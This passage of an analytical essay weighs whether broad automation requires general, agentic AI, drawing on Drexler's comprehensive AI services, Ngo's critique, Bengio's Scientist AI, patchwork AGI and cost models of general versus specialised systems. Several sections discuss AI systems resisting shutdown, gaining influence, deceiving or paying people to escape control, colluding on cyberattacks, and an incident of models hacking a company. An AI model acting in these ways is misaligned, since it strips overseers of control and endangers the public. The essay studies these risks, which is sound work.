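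Suppose finding protein shapes used to make up 2% of the cost of developing a drug. With σ at 0.5, Benjamin Jones's formula for research gives a speedup factor of (1/0.98)², so even a perfect, free AlphaFold would speed up drug development by only about 4%. The gain would be larger if knowing the shapes also reduced failed trials.

Covering the whole research process would take more specialised systems and a way to connect them. Zitnik thinks AI will need to reason over days to months to link each experimental result to the next hypothesis, though scientists would still choose the experiments.

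### Drexler's system of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a way to cover every task without a general agent. The basic unit is a service, which the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as an AI system that produces a limited result for a particular task, within set limits on time and resources.

An AI service can combine broad knowledge with a narrow job. Drexler's example is translation, where the job ends once the text is translated. Translating well may require knowing a lot of history, psychology and chemistry, but a system that uses this knowledge only to translate doesn't need to plan for the future.

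New tasks keep appearing, so a fixed list of services wouldn't be enough. Drexler's answer is that AI could also develop new services. Suppose a port wants a system that inspects containers. One service would turn the port's request into a specification. Others would propose designs, train the inspection system and test it, and another would collect complaints once the port was using it. The inspection system wouldn't learn to do anything else. If it needed improving, the development services would produce a new version. AI could speed up AI research in the same way, without any system rewriting itself.

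Drexler therefore sees no need for a single agent with its own long-term goals. People pay for results, such as a car driven or a theorem proved, and a general agent would need the same skills as the specialised services to deliver them. Separate services are easier to test, and users can have rival services check each other's work.

Drexler's proposal still contains a lot of generality. Each finished service may be narrow, but the services that develop them must together be able to handle any request. Drexler treats "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" as equivalent to "general" in "artificial general intelligence". How much of the economy such a system could cover then depends on the cost of developing each additional service.

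Drexler wrote the report before a single large language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Four years later, he accepted that such models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought. He also pointed out that developers usually adapt a general model to a particular job with extra training or instructions, so general models make specialised systems easier to build.

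*Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) also argues that the computing used to train one large model could instead train many smaller ones. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) multiplied by the amount of training text. Larger models also need proportionally more text, so a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computing to train. The computing needed for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each.

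Those 10,000 small models have 50 trillion parameters between them, a hundred times as many as the large one. Even if each used four fifths of its parameters for the same basic language skills, 10 trillion in total would remain for specialised knowledge. But a model that small might not reason well enough to use its specialised knowledge.

Drexler acknowledges that the calculation also leaves out a lot of work. Somebody has to decide where a specialised system would be useful, collect its training data and judge its output, and people who know cardiology rarely know how to train models. He expects AI to take over much of this work and large models to become coordinators. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later overview of his ideas, competing models propose plans, people choose among the plans, and specialised systems carry out the parts.

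### Why one system may work better

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the original proposal with Drexler and replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do them all, but he expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually.

One of his reasons is that people use the same abilities for most tasks. A lawyer and a site manager both need to understand language, remember what others have promised and notice when a plan is failing. Building these abilities once may be cheaper than building them into every service, an example of economies of scope. A system that has them could also pick up new tasks quickly, without retraining.

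Ngo also doubted that people could divide some work at all. While writing his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the reply.

The success of language models since then supports Ngo's view on shared abilities, because the same broad training proved useful for legal, medical and programming work. But the finished systems don't have to be general agents, because a company can train one general model and then restrict each copy to a separate job.

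Ngo's objection about the coordinator is harder to answer. Combining services to do unfamiliar work takes a broad understanding of the world, and a large plan takes a long time to carry out. A coordinator with goals of its own could use the services as tools to achieve them. Competition would make this worse, because a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice is an unnecessary expense. Without the executive, the combined system might pursue an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

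Drexler's best reply is to divide up the coordinator's work as well, with some systems proposing plans, others criticising them and people making the decisions. That could work for building a hospital, where most decisions can wait a day. It is less convincing for defending a computer network, where an attacker may do the damage before anyone has read the plans.

### Broad knowledge without goals

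Drexler tries to do without a general agent by dividing up the work. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues instead propose a single system with very broad knowledge, which they call Scientist AI. They argue that AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, the ability to act on the world and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

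The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the evidence, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights.

Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. A drug has a 90% chance of helping mice if the first is true and a 10% chance if the second is true. The system would give the drug a 50% chance of working. Its predictions also show that the experiment is worth running, because a success would raise the probability of the first theory from 50% to 90%. If both theories gave the drug the same chance, the result couldn't help researchers choose between them. Scientists could therefore use the system to design experiments, even though it has no preference about their results.

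The project is at an early stage. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from donors, to build the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Causing serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and the training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers.

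The proof relies on several assumptions, and the design needs a method for labelling training text so that the system can distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true". The paper gives requirements for that method but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor.

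According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will start as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. So there is no evidence yet on how well Scientist AI would do research.

Even a successful Scientist AI would cover only part of the economy's work, because it makes predictions, and jobs such as wiring a building require physical action. The 2025 paper suggests that narrow agents, such as self-driving cars or laboratory robots, might be safe enough if their abilities were limited and a guardrail checked their actions. It also notes that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, and then doing it.

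The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems without agency will fall behind because agents can choose which data to collect and which tools to use, which makes them more intelligent as well as more useful. Scientist AI could address part of this objection by recommending experiments, but people or other software would still have to run them.

### General ability from a network of narrow agents

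A collection of specialised systems could also become general without anyone planning it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this possibility "patchwork AGI". In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One takes the request and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

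They expect companies to build such networks because the most capable general models are too expensive for most tasks. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills. General ability could then develop gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better coordinator.

Patchwork AGI might go unnoticed at first, because developers usually test one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring which tasks groups of agents can perform that no member can perform alone. The network could also include people. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical work, the researchers would still count it as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

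If they are right, the fourth premise is wrong about individual systems but partly right about AI as a whole. Narrow agents could together cover nearly every task, but the network they formed would have general ability.

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 call for building large systems from small parts. Belcak and colleagues argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models are good enough, and cheaper, for many of the repetitive jobs that agents do. They would combine different models where the work needs general conversation. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also treats small models as the default but reserves large ones for the hardest cases, such as judgements that affect safety.

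*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) goes further and proposes what it calls domain-specific superintelligence. A coordinator, usually a small model, splits each request into pieces and sends them to expert models trained on selected material. But using a small coordinator to save money may make the results worse. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), researchers gave each model part of the information about a maze and had the models solve it together. They did worse when a weaker model led. A maze is much simpler than most work, but coordinating real projects is unlikely to be easier.

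Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AI should specialise instead of aiming for generality. Yet the intelligence they propose could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. If a single system could do that, it might be specialised at any one time but still become general over a year by learning new tasks. They therefore argue against training one system to do everything at once, but their proposal still relies on a very general ability to learn.

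### Pricing the long tail

The proposals agree that specialists can do common, repetitive work. Rare tasks are harder to cover, because a specialist costs a lot to develop even if few people need it. The following steps give a rough estimate of how much of the economy specialists would cover:

1. Group together tasks that need the same skills and similar data.
2. Count the groups. Each needs one specialist.
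3. Estimate what each specialist would save and what it would cost to build and maintain.
4. Add the cost of sending it the right work, connecting it to other systems and updating it as tasks change.
5. Add up the income of the groups for which a specialist doesn't pay.

The result depends heavily on how broadly the tasks are grouped in the first step. One specialised system can probably review both leases and employment contracts, but it would need very different training to diagnose a rash. With broader groups, fewer systems are needed, but each is harder to build and closer to a general system.

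Suppose people earn $1 trillion a year from their work, and a specialised system can do its group's work for half of what people cost. Building and maintaining each system costs $40 million a year, and the extra work in the fourth step costs another $20 million. All these numbers, including the income of each group, are invented.

| Groups of tasks | Number of groups | Yearly income of each | Share of all income | Yearly saving per specialist | Pays at $40 million? | Pays at $60 million? |
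|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | $50 billion | 50% | $25 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 100 | $2 billion | 20% | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Small | 2,000 | $100 million | 20% | $50 million | Yes | No |
| Tail | 50,000 | $2 million | 10% | $1 million | No | No |

If we count only the $40 million, a specialist pays for itself when its group earns more than $80 million a year, so 2,110 specialists cover 90% of income. At the full cost of $60 million, a group has to earn more than $120 million. The small groups earn less than that, which leaves 110 specialists covering 70% of income. Covering every group would take 52,110 specialists and cost about $3.1 trillion a year, three times the total income from the work.

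The uncovered tasks limit growth only if some of them are bottlenecks, as diagnosing a rare fault in a power station might be. If all of them are essential and displaced workers can move into them, a σ of 0.5 means output can rise at most 11-fold when the uncovered tasks account for 30% of income, and 100-fold when they account for 10%. If σ is 0.3, the limits are 5.6-fold and 27-fold.

The Baumol effect makes some of the uncovered tasks worth automating later. As workers move into the remaining 30%, each group of tasks there ends up with 3.3 times as much labour. At the original wage rates, the wages in a small group would then total $333 million, which is enough to pay for a specialised system even if the cost of building one rises in line with wages.

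Once specialists take over the small groups too, everyone works in the tail. Each tail group then earns $20 million at the original wages, which is still below the $120 million threshold, so people keep these tasks unless the cost of a specialist falls from $60 million to less than $10 million.

Drexler's development services are meant to make specialists that cheap. A sixfold fall in cost seems plausible when AI writes most of the code, but data may be a bigger obstacle. A group that earns $2 million a year employs perhaps 20 to 40 people, who may not produce enough examples to train a specialist or test it properly.

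New tasks add to the gap. If new tasks worth 2% of income appear each year and a specialised system takes two years to build, people will always be doing tasks worth about 4% of income, even if the systems cost almost nothing.

A general model could take over much of the tail. Suppose it needs no separate development for each group but costs more to run than a specialist, so it saves only a quarter of the cost of having people do the work. At the original incomes, it is a better choice than a specialist for any group that earns less than $240 million a year. It would save $75 billion a year across the small and tail groups. If the model costs less than that to develop and maintain, the cheapest way to cover all the work is specialists for the 110 largest groups and the general model for the rest.

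The example therefore supports the fourth premise's claim about generality, at least until specialised systems become much cheaper. It doesn't support the claim about agency, because a general model can do one bounded job at a time and keep no goals after the job ends.

### Which risks specialisation would remove

A translation system that can't run a laboratory or move money has fewer ways to cause harm than a general agent, and people can test it more thoroughly because its job is narrow. But a specialist in designing viruses would still be dangerous, and Drexler expects advanced services to help people who intend harm. Specialists may also do things together that none could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could collude, and that it may be hard to tell which was responsible for the damage. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents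 from 2026 in which agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Drexler argues that critics and monitors with different training would make collusion difficult, but this protection is weaker if all the agents come from the same model.

### Mistaking roles for specialists

A company may advertise a team of AI agents that includes a lawyer, an accountant and a researcher. These may all be copies of one general model with different instructions. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents in a network could be copies of a single model, which would reduce conflicts between them.

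The success of such a team shows that dividing up the work is useful, but not that narrow systems can cover it, because each agent's underlying model could also do the others' jobs. If the accounting agent can review a contract when given the legal agent's instructions, the team is relying on a general model. AlphaFold is a narrow system and couldn't review a contract whatever instructions it received.

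## Estimate the commercial pull toward general models

Even if specialised systems could do every task, companies would build general ones wherever those were cheaper. In the long-tail example, a general model was the better choice for rare tasks because it needed no separate development for each. It may also be cheaper for many common tasks, since a company that has already trained a general model can adapt it to another task at little extra cost.

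### The number of uses at which a general model wins

Economies of scope exist when producing two things together costs less than producing each alone:

$$C(A \text{ and } B) < C(A) + C(B)$$

Suppose it costs $900 million to train a general model and $4 million to adapt it to each use, while a specialised model built from scratch costs $40 million per use. These numbers are invented and cover one generation of models, which lasts a year. For *n* uses, the general model is cheaper when

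$$900 + 4n < 40n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{900}{40-4} = 25$$

| Uses | One general model | Separate specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $904 million | $40 million |
| 10 | $940 million | $400 million |
| 25 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 100 | $1.3 billion | $4 billion |
| 1,000 | $4.9 billion | $40 billion |

The threshold of 25 uses matters when a company decides whether to train the general model. After training, the $900 million is already spent, and each new use costs $4 million instead of $40 million. A company that trained a model with 30 uses in mind therefore has good reason to look for a hundred more.

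Real costs have a similar structure, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Developers pay a large fixed cost to train a model on general data, a much smaller one to adapt it to each area, and a low cost each time someone uses it. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Korinek and Vipra expect very large economies of scope, because the same model can check code, plan a holiday or give health advice.

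*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of their work, describes a different saving. One company can produce several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can. This favours large companies but not general models, since a large company could sell a hundred specialised ones. The pull towards general models comes only from costs that many uses share within a single model.

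The break-even threshold can also rise as training becomes more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the most advanced models has roughly tripled every year. If the training cost in the example tripled twice and nothing else changed, the general model would need 225 uses to break even. Companies would then have to find many more uses for the model, or it would have to be worth more in each one.

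### Where the savings come from

Most of the saving comes from training once on general data, but skills also transfer between fields. OpenAI's general models design proteins by combining mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology with the ability to code, and they follow instructions in ordinary language. A company that trained a model only on proteins would have to get those other abilities elsewhere.

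A general model is also cheaper to sell, because one contract, one security review and one support team can serve many uses. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in forms, updating customer records, research, data analysis and testing software. A customer who buys it for one of these jobs can try it on the others, or on a task nobody foresaw, without making another purchase or waiting for a specialised system.

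Learning from users is a weaker advantage than people often assume. Korinek and Vipra say that data from users is not the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a company with less data can catch up if additional data loses value quickly enough. They take recursive self-improvement more seriously. A general model has a clear advantage there over one that only predicts protein shapes, because it can write code for its successor.

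### When a specialised model pays

Specialised models are often smaller, so they cost less to run. In September 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for every 100,000 tokens (short fragments of text) that its GPT-4o model generated. If a contract review takes 200,000 tokens, it costs $2, compared with $50 for the lawyer in the earlier example. A specialised model at a tenth of the price would save $1.80 per review. It would need 20 million reviews a year to recover the extra $36 million it cost to develop.

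Few uses are that large, although spam filtering and web search are. Falling prices raise the volume required. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 18 months. If both models' prices fell by that much again, the specialised model would save about 14 cents per review and need 250 million reviews.

An agent that generates 10 million tokens on a long project costs $100 at the 2024 price, so a specialised model at a tenth of the price saves $90 per project and pays for itself after 400,000 projects. As AI does more long, expensive work, a company gains more by building a cheaper model for its most common projects.

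A general model can be too slow for some jobs. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. That may be fine for preparing a report, but blocking a fraudulent card payment requires an answer in a fraction of a second.

Private data gives its owner an advantage, but the owner doesn't have to build a model from scratch to use it. Korinek and Vipra give the example of a healthcare provider that adapts GPT-4 using its own treatment records. Companies can also adapt open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone may download and modify. If adapting one costs $8 million, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 25 uses to 225, and a much larger share of the market goes to products that do one job. But those products still depend on someone having trained a general model and released it for free.

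### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on text that was just over half financial. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's general model, GPT-4, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was still better at picking out the names of people, companies and places. GPT-4 was probably far more expensive to train, so its success reflects higher spending as well as broader training, but a company that sells to every industry can afford to spend more.

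In medicine, the lead alternated between models adapted to the field and a general one. Google adapted its general PaLM 2 model to medical questions, and in 2023 the resulting Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on a test based on the American medical licensing exam. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any extra medical training (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). They selected helpful examples and combined several answers, which makes each question more expensive to answer. In 2024 Google adapted its newer general model, Gemini, and reached 91.1%.

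So specialised training kept helping, but each medical model had to start from a recent general one to stay ahead. The advantage can also be small. In April 2026 OpenAI offered selected customers GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that scored 75.1% on a test of biological data analysis, compared with 73.2% for the company's general GPT-5.4. A two-point lead may be worth paying for in drug research, but probably not if the next general model erases it within months.

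### Protein design in 2026

Protein design is a harder test of the commercial pull toward general models because specialised models have been so successful there, as AlphaFold was at predicting protein shapes. OpenAI itself trained a separate protein model, GPT-4b micro, in 2025.

By August 2026, general models could run specialised ones. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a target protein. Claude chose where each binder should attach, ran publicly available design models, and selected candidates with almost no human help. Laboratories confirmed that 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) were binders, and found at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as a typical success rate.

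*Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) attributes the result to Claude's skill in combining tools that protein designers already use every day. Anthropic also gave Claude about 30,000 tokens of instructions containing a lot of expert knowledge. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested the designs, expects this division of labour to continue, with general models planning the work, specialised models designing the proteins and automated laboratories testing them.

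Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could do much of the design work themselves, using reasoning and ordinary code. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists the main computer tests, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the laboratory comparison in the last row.

| Test | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
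|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Binders that worked in the laboratory | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion, in 2023) |

The computer tests somewhat overstate how well the general models perform. OpenAI's 43.7% comes from an unreleased internal model, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. The models may also have memorised parts of some benchmarks. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs attached to their targets, and 18 of those 35 were for a single target.

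Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for the binders and chose which candidates to test. OpenAI says success rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen the candidates and what they count as binding, so the gap between 10.9% and 19% is only a rough guide. Its models remain worse than specialised ones at predicting a complete protein's shape.

Specialised models are still improving. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced the open-source model RFdiffusion3 in October. It did better than the previous version on 37 of 41 enzyme designs in computer tests and was about ten times faster, according to 科学网's *生成式AI能从原子层面设计蛋白质* (2026).

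凤凰网 points out that if general models can handle protein design, a company could buy one GPT-6 subscription instead of paying for separate tools. But the tools Claude used were publicly available, so the larger saving is probably in experts' time. Anthropic says running such tools normally takes a computational specialist days or weeks. It now sells Claude Science, a version of Claude for scientists that comes connected to more than 60 scientific databases.

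Companies could still keep using the specialised models for their accuracy. Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests for Claude's designs cost at least $100,000, or about $76 per design. At that price, finding a working binder costs about $280 if 27% of designs succeed and about $700 if 10.9% do. A company that needs hundreds of binders would save more by using the best specialised models than by cancelling them, at least until general models reach the same success rate.

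Customers will probably deal directly with a general model that runs specialised models in the background. The general model's provider would then have most of the commercial relationship, even where the general model does little of the technical work. The specialised models may depend on universities and public funding, as RFdiffusion already does to some extent.

### Competition between general models

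Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft in September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. A year later, 14 companies had produced better models than the original GPT-4. The top two were so close in quality that users comparing their answers would prefer the leader's only about 52% of the time.

Such fierce competition pushed prices down until they barely covered the cost of running the models, but it did not lead these companies to specialise in different parts of the market. Customers therefore paid for little of the training, and anyone selling a specialised model had to recover its full development cost while competing with rivals who were not recovering theirs. As long as investors tolerate such losses, the pull towards general models is stronger than the underlying costs justify.

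The losses may not last. Korinek and Vipra warn that rising training costs, users' habits and ties to cloud-computing companies could leave one or a few suppliers, as happened with digital platforms. In the example, a monopolist could charge each customer almost $40 million a year before a specialised model became cheaper. With 100 uses, that would bring in nearly $4 billion for a model that cost $1.3 billion. High prices would weaken the commercial pull toward general models, and the threat of specialised models would limit those prices even if nobody built one.

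### Taxes, licensing and liability

Governments could make general models less attractive by taxing their training, but the effect would be small. In the example, a 100% tax raises the training cost to $1.8 billion and the threshold from 25 uses to 50. If the model has 1,000 uses, the training cost would have to reach $36 billion before specialised models were cheaper, which would take a tax of 3,900%.

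Rules that apply to each use have a much larger effect. Suppose a regulator requires separate approval for every use, and approval costs $10 million for a specialised model but $50 million for a general one, because a general model changes often and can fail in more ways. Each use then costs $54 million with the general model and $50 million with a specialised one, so the general model is more expensive no matter how many uses it has.

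The effect of liability is less predictable. If companies have to pay for the harm their systems cause, they will prefer whichever system makes fewer costly mistakes, and that could well be the general one. Large suppliers can also absorb a lawsuit that would bankrupt a small specialist.

A rule restricting open-weight models would be meant to reduce the danger from general models, but it could send more customers to the companies that sell them. Korinek and Vipra accept that releasing very capable models openly may become too dangerous. But if companies could no longer adapt open models for $8 million and had to build specialised models for $40 million, the threshold in the example would fall from 225 uses back to 25.

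There is little direct evidence on these policies. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, but most of them resemble fixed costs, so the arithmetic suggests a weak effect. Korinek and Vipra argue that AI should face the same professional licensing and liability rules as people in each industry. They describe American hospitals where nurses may overrule an algorithm with a doctor's approval, but face penalties if the algorithm was right. This shows that liability rules can change how much people rely on AI, but not whether people would choose a narrower system.

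In August 2026 Anthropic was blocking life-science research in its most capable model because the same skills could help someone develop a biological weapon. It planned to give approved scientists access. Concern about misuse narrowed what most customers could do with the model, but Anthropic restricted a general model rather than building a specialised one. If regulators accept such restrictions, even strict rules for particular uses may leave the underlying models as general as before.

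### The usual mistake

A general model can be the cheapest option without being technically necessary, though people often confuse the two. With 100 uses, the general model in the example costs $1.3 billion and the specialised models cost $4 billion. Specialised models could therefore provide all 100 services for another $2.7 billion a year, or about 5% of the services' value if they were worth $50 billion a year. But every company would choose the general model, so an observer might wrongly conclude from the market that nothing else could do the work.

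The fourth premise in the chain is that near-total coverage needs general AI. Evidence that companies prefer general models supports only a weaker claim about what they will build. The two claims are equivalent only when specialised systems cost more than the work is worth, as in the long-tail example.

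## Compare when the gains arrive with when the dangers do

Companies will probably build general AI even if it isn't technically necessary. The remaining claims are that general AI with long-horizon agency risks catastrophe, and that this risk therefore comes with the largest gains. The last claim also depends on whether the dangers and the gains arrive at the same time. If a danger appears when AI can do a tenth of all tasks, giving up only the gains that require 99% won't avoid it.

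### Autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system

Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AI becomes most dangerous when one system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Most software lacks at least one. A chess program plays brilliantly without help but can do nothing else, while a chatbot that waits for instructions can do many things but has little autonomy. People have all three, and Aguirre thinks a system that matched people in all three could replace workers wholesale.

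Aguirre gives two reasons why such a system would be hard to control. First, developers can train AI to behave well, but they have no method for making it care about what people want, so the good behaviour may stop once the system can get away with behaving differently. Second, almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gain money and influence and to resist being shut down. He compares this with companies, which pursue profit by lobbying against regulation or hiding evidence of harm.

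The comparison also suggests that the bottleneck tasks that hold back growth are a safeguard as long as people do them. A company planning a fraud needs accountants and engineers, any of whom may refuse or call the police. AI systems likewise depend on people while people repair the power lines and run the chip factories. Once machines do that work, people can no longer stop AI systems by refusing to do it.

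One reply is that specialised systems could together cover every task, but they would have to collude before they could do without people. Another is that risk depends on more than ability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that it also depends on where people use a system, which tools they give it and what they permit it to do. Scientist AI, for example, would have broad knowledge but no goals. Aguirre favours "Tool AI", which avoids combining all three properties at a high level, and he wants developers who do combine them to face strict liability for any harm.

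Restricting permissions is probably the best of these protections today, but the *Playbook* predicts that it will weaken because companies gain more from AI when they trust it with more. Checking less often also saves money, as in the month-long project described earlier.

The argument about doing without people also overlooks that an AI system could get people to help it. A system that couldn't repair a power line could pay someone to do it or deceive them into doing it. It could therefore escape control long before machines did every job.

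### Why harm may come first

A Princeton (2026) summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk suggests that if weak links delay explosive growth for 75 years, humanity may have time to deal with AI's existential risks. Jones drew similar comfort from his simulations, but by June he was "probably more worried than I was a year ago", he says in an interview published by McDowell (2026).

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay AI's large gains but may speed up its risks. In a chain of 20 links, making 17 infinitely strong achieves little while the other three stay weak, but breaking any one link makes the whole chain useless. AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if it can't drive a truck.

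Jones has been on leave from Stanford since mid-2026 to work at the Anthropic Institute, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. The connection is relevant because Anthropic sells advanced AI and also warns about its dangers. But Jones's slides for a talk on 1 May already included the argument.

### A chain of ten tasks

Suppose supplying a city with food takes ten tasks, from growing it to collecting payment. Each task can handle one unit, and total output equals the smallest capacity among them. Three of the tasks (ordering, warehousing and payment) run on software. An attacker needs to stop only one task to halt the supply, and chooses the most exposed. All the numbers are invented.

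| Stage | Output | Attacker's yearly chance of stopping the chain |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1% |
| AI makes the three software tasks ten times as productive, and also helps attackers | 1 | 20% |
| Defenders secure two of the three software systems | 1 | 20% |
| Defenders secure all three | 1 | 1% |
| AI makes all ten tasks ten times as productive, and defenders keep up | 10 | 1% |

The danger rises twentyfold before output rises at all. Defence also has a weak-link problem, because securing two systems does not help while the third is open to attack.

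Output follows the smallest capacity only when σ is zero. The growth formula gives the results for other values. Here, one of ten equally weighted tasks grows tenfold or shrinks to a tenth of its size, while the others stay the same.

| σ | One task grows tenfold | One task shrinks to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | −90% |
| 0.3 | +5% | −74% |
| 0.5 | +10% | −47% |
| 1 | +26% | −21% |
| 2 | +48% | −13% |

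The asymmetry is large only if σ is well below 1. Anyone who accepts the first premise, that tasks are complements, should therefore expect damage to one task to be costly. Someone who rejects that premise because the economy adapts easily has reason to worry less about both such damage and slow growth. But adapting takes time, so σ is probably lower during a sudden attack than over a decade of growth.

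Even a severe failure may be brief. At σ = 0.5, losing nine tenths of one task for a week reduces a year's output by about 0.9%. A pandemic that began with a stolen or engineered virus would be different, because repairing the laboratory wouldn't reverse the deaths.

Economies also have backups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more automation need not make an economy less stable if the economy has diverse systems and reliable fallbacks. If an attacker has a 20% chance of stopping each of a city's two payment systems, the chance of stopping both is 4% when the systems are independent, but could still be 20% when they rely on the same flawed software.

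### Weaknesses in cryptography

A case from December 2026 shows how early such a hazard can appear. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) also concludes that a general collapse of cryptography isn't imminent. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from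 now. They told the US government about the weaknesses and are keeping their methods secret.

One flaw in a widely used method can expose every system that relies on it, and each system stays exposed until it is changed. The hazard also arrived while American productivity was growing by only about 2% a year and people still did most physical work. This is good evidence that strong ability in one field can be dangerous long before full automation.

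It isn't evidence of actual damage, though, and outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are while the methods remain secret. It also doesn't show that a specialised system could have found them, because the companies haven't described the models, which may well be general ones.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported earlier findings that affected no systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that AI was becoming good at finding cryptographic flaws at an ideal moment, because the world was already replacing its older methods and could test the new ones first. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would defeat all the mathematical problems cryptography relies on.

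There may be less time to prepare for ordinary hacking. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, including attacks on hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell the defences they recommend, but incidents had already occurred. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

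The same abilities help defenders find and fix flaws, so it matters whether attacks or defences come first. Chan and colleagues note that automated AI research could bring offensive abilities before the defences against them, and that institutions may not speed up along with the technology. They add that the situation could still be stable if using an offensive ability would also be catastrophic for the attacker. This risk might restrain a government, but it wouldn't prevent an accident or stop someone who doesn't care about surviving.

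### Which risks depend on breadth

Jones distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. In the "bad actor" case, a person uses AI to do something terrible, such as designing a deadly virus. He compares this with nuclear weapons, which have been manageable partly because so few people control them. If one person in a billion would use such a weapon, giving it to 10,000 people would probably be safe, but among eight billion people about eight would use it. This risk depends on how many people have access to one dangerous ability, even if the AI can do nothing else.

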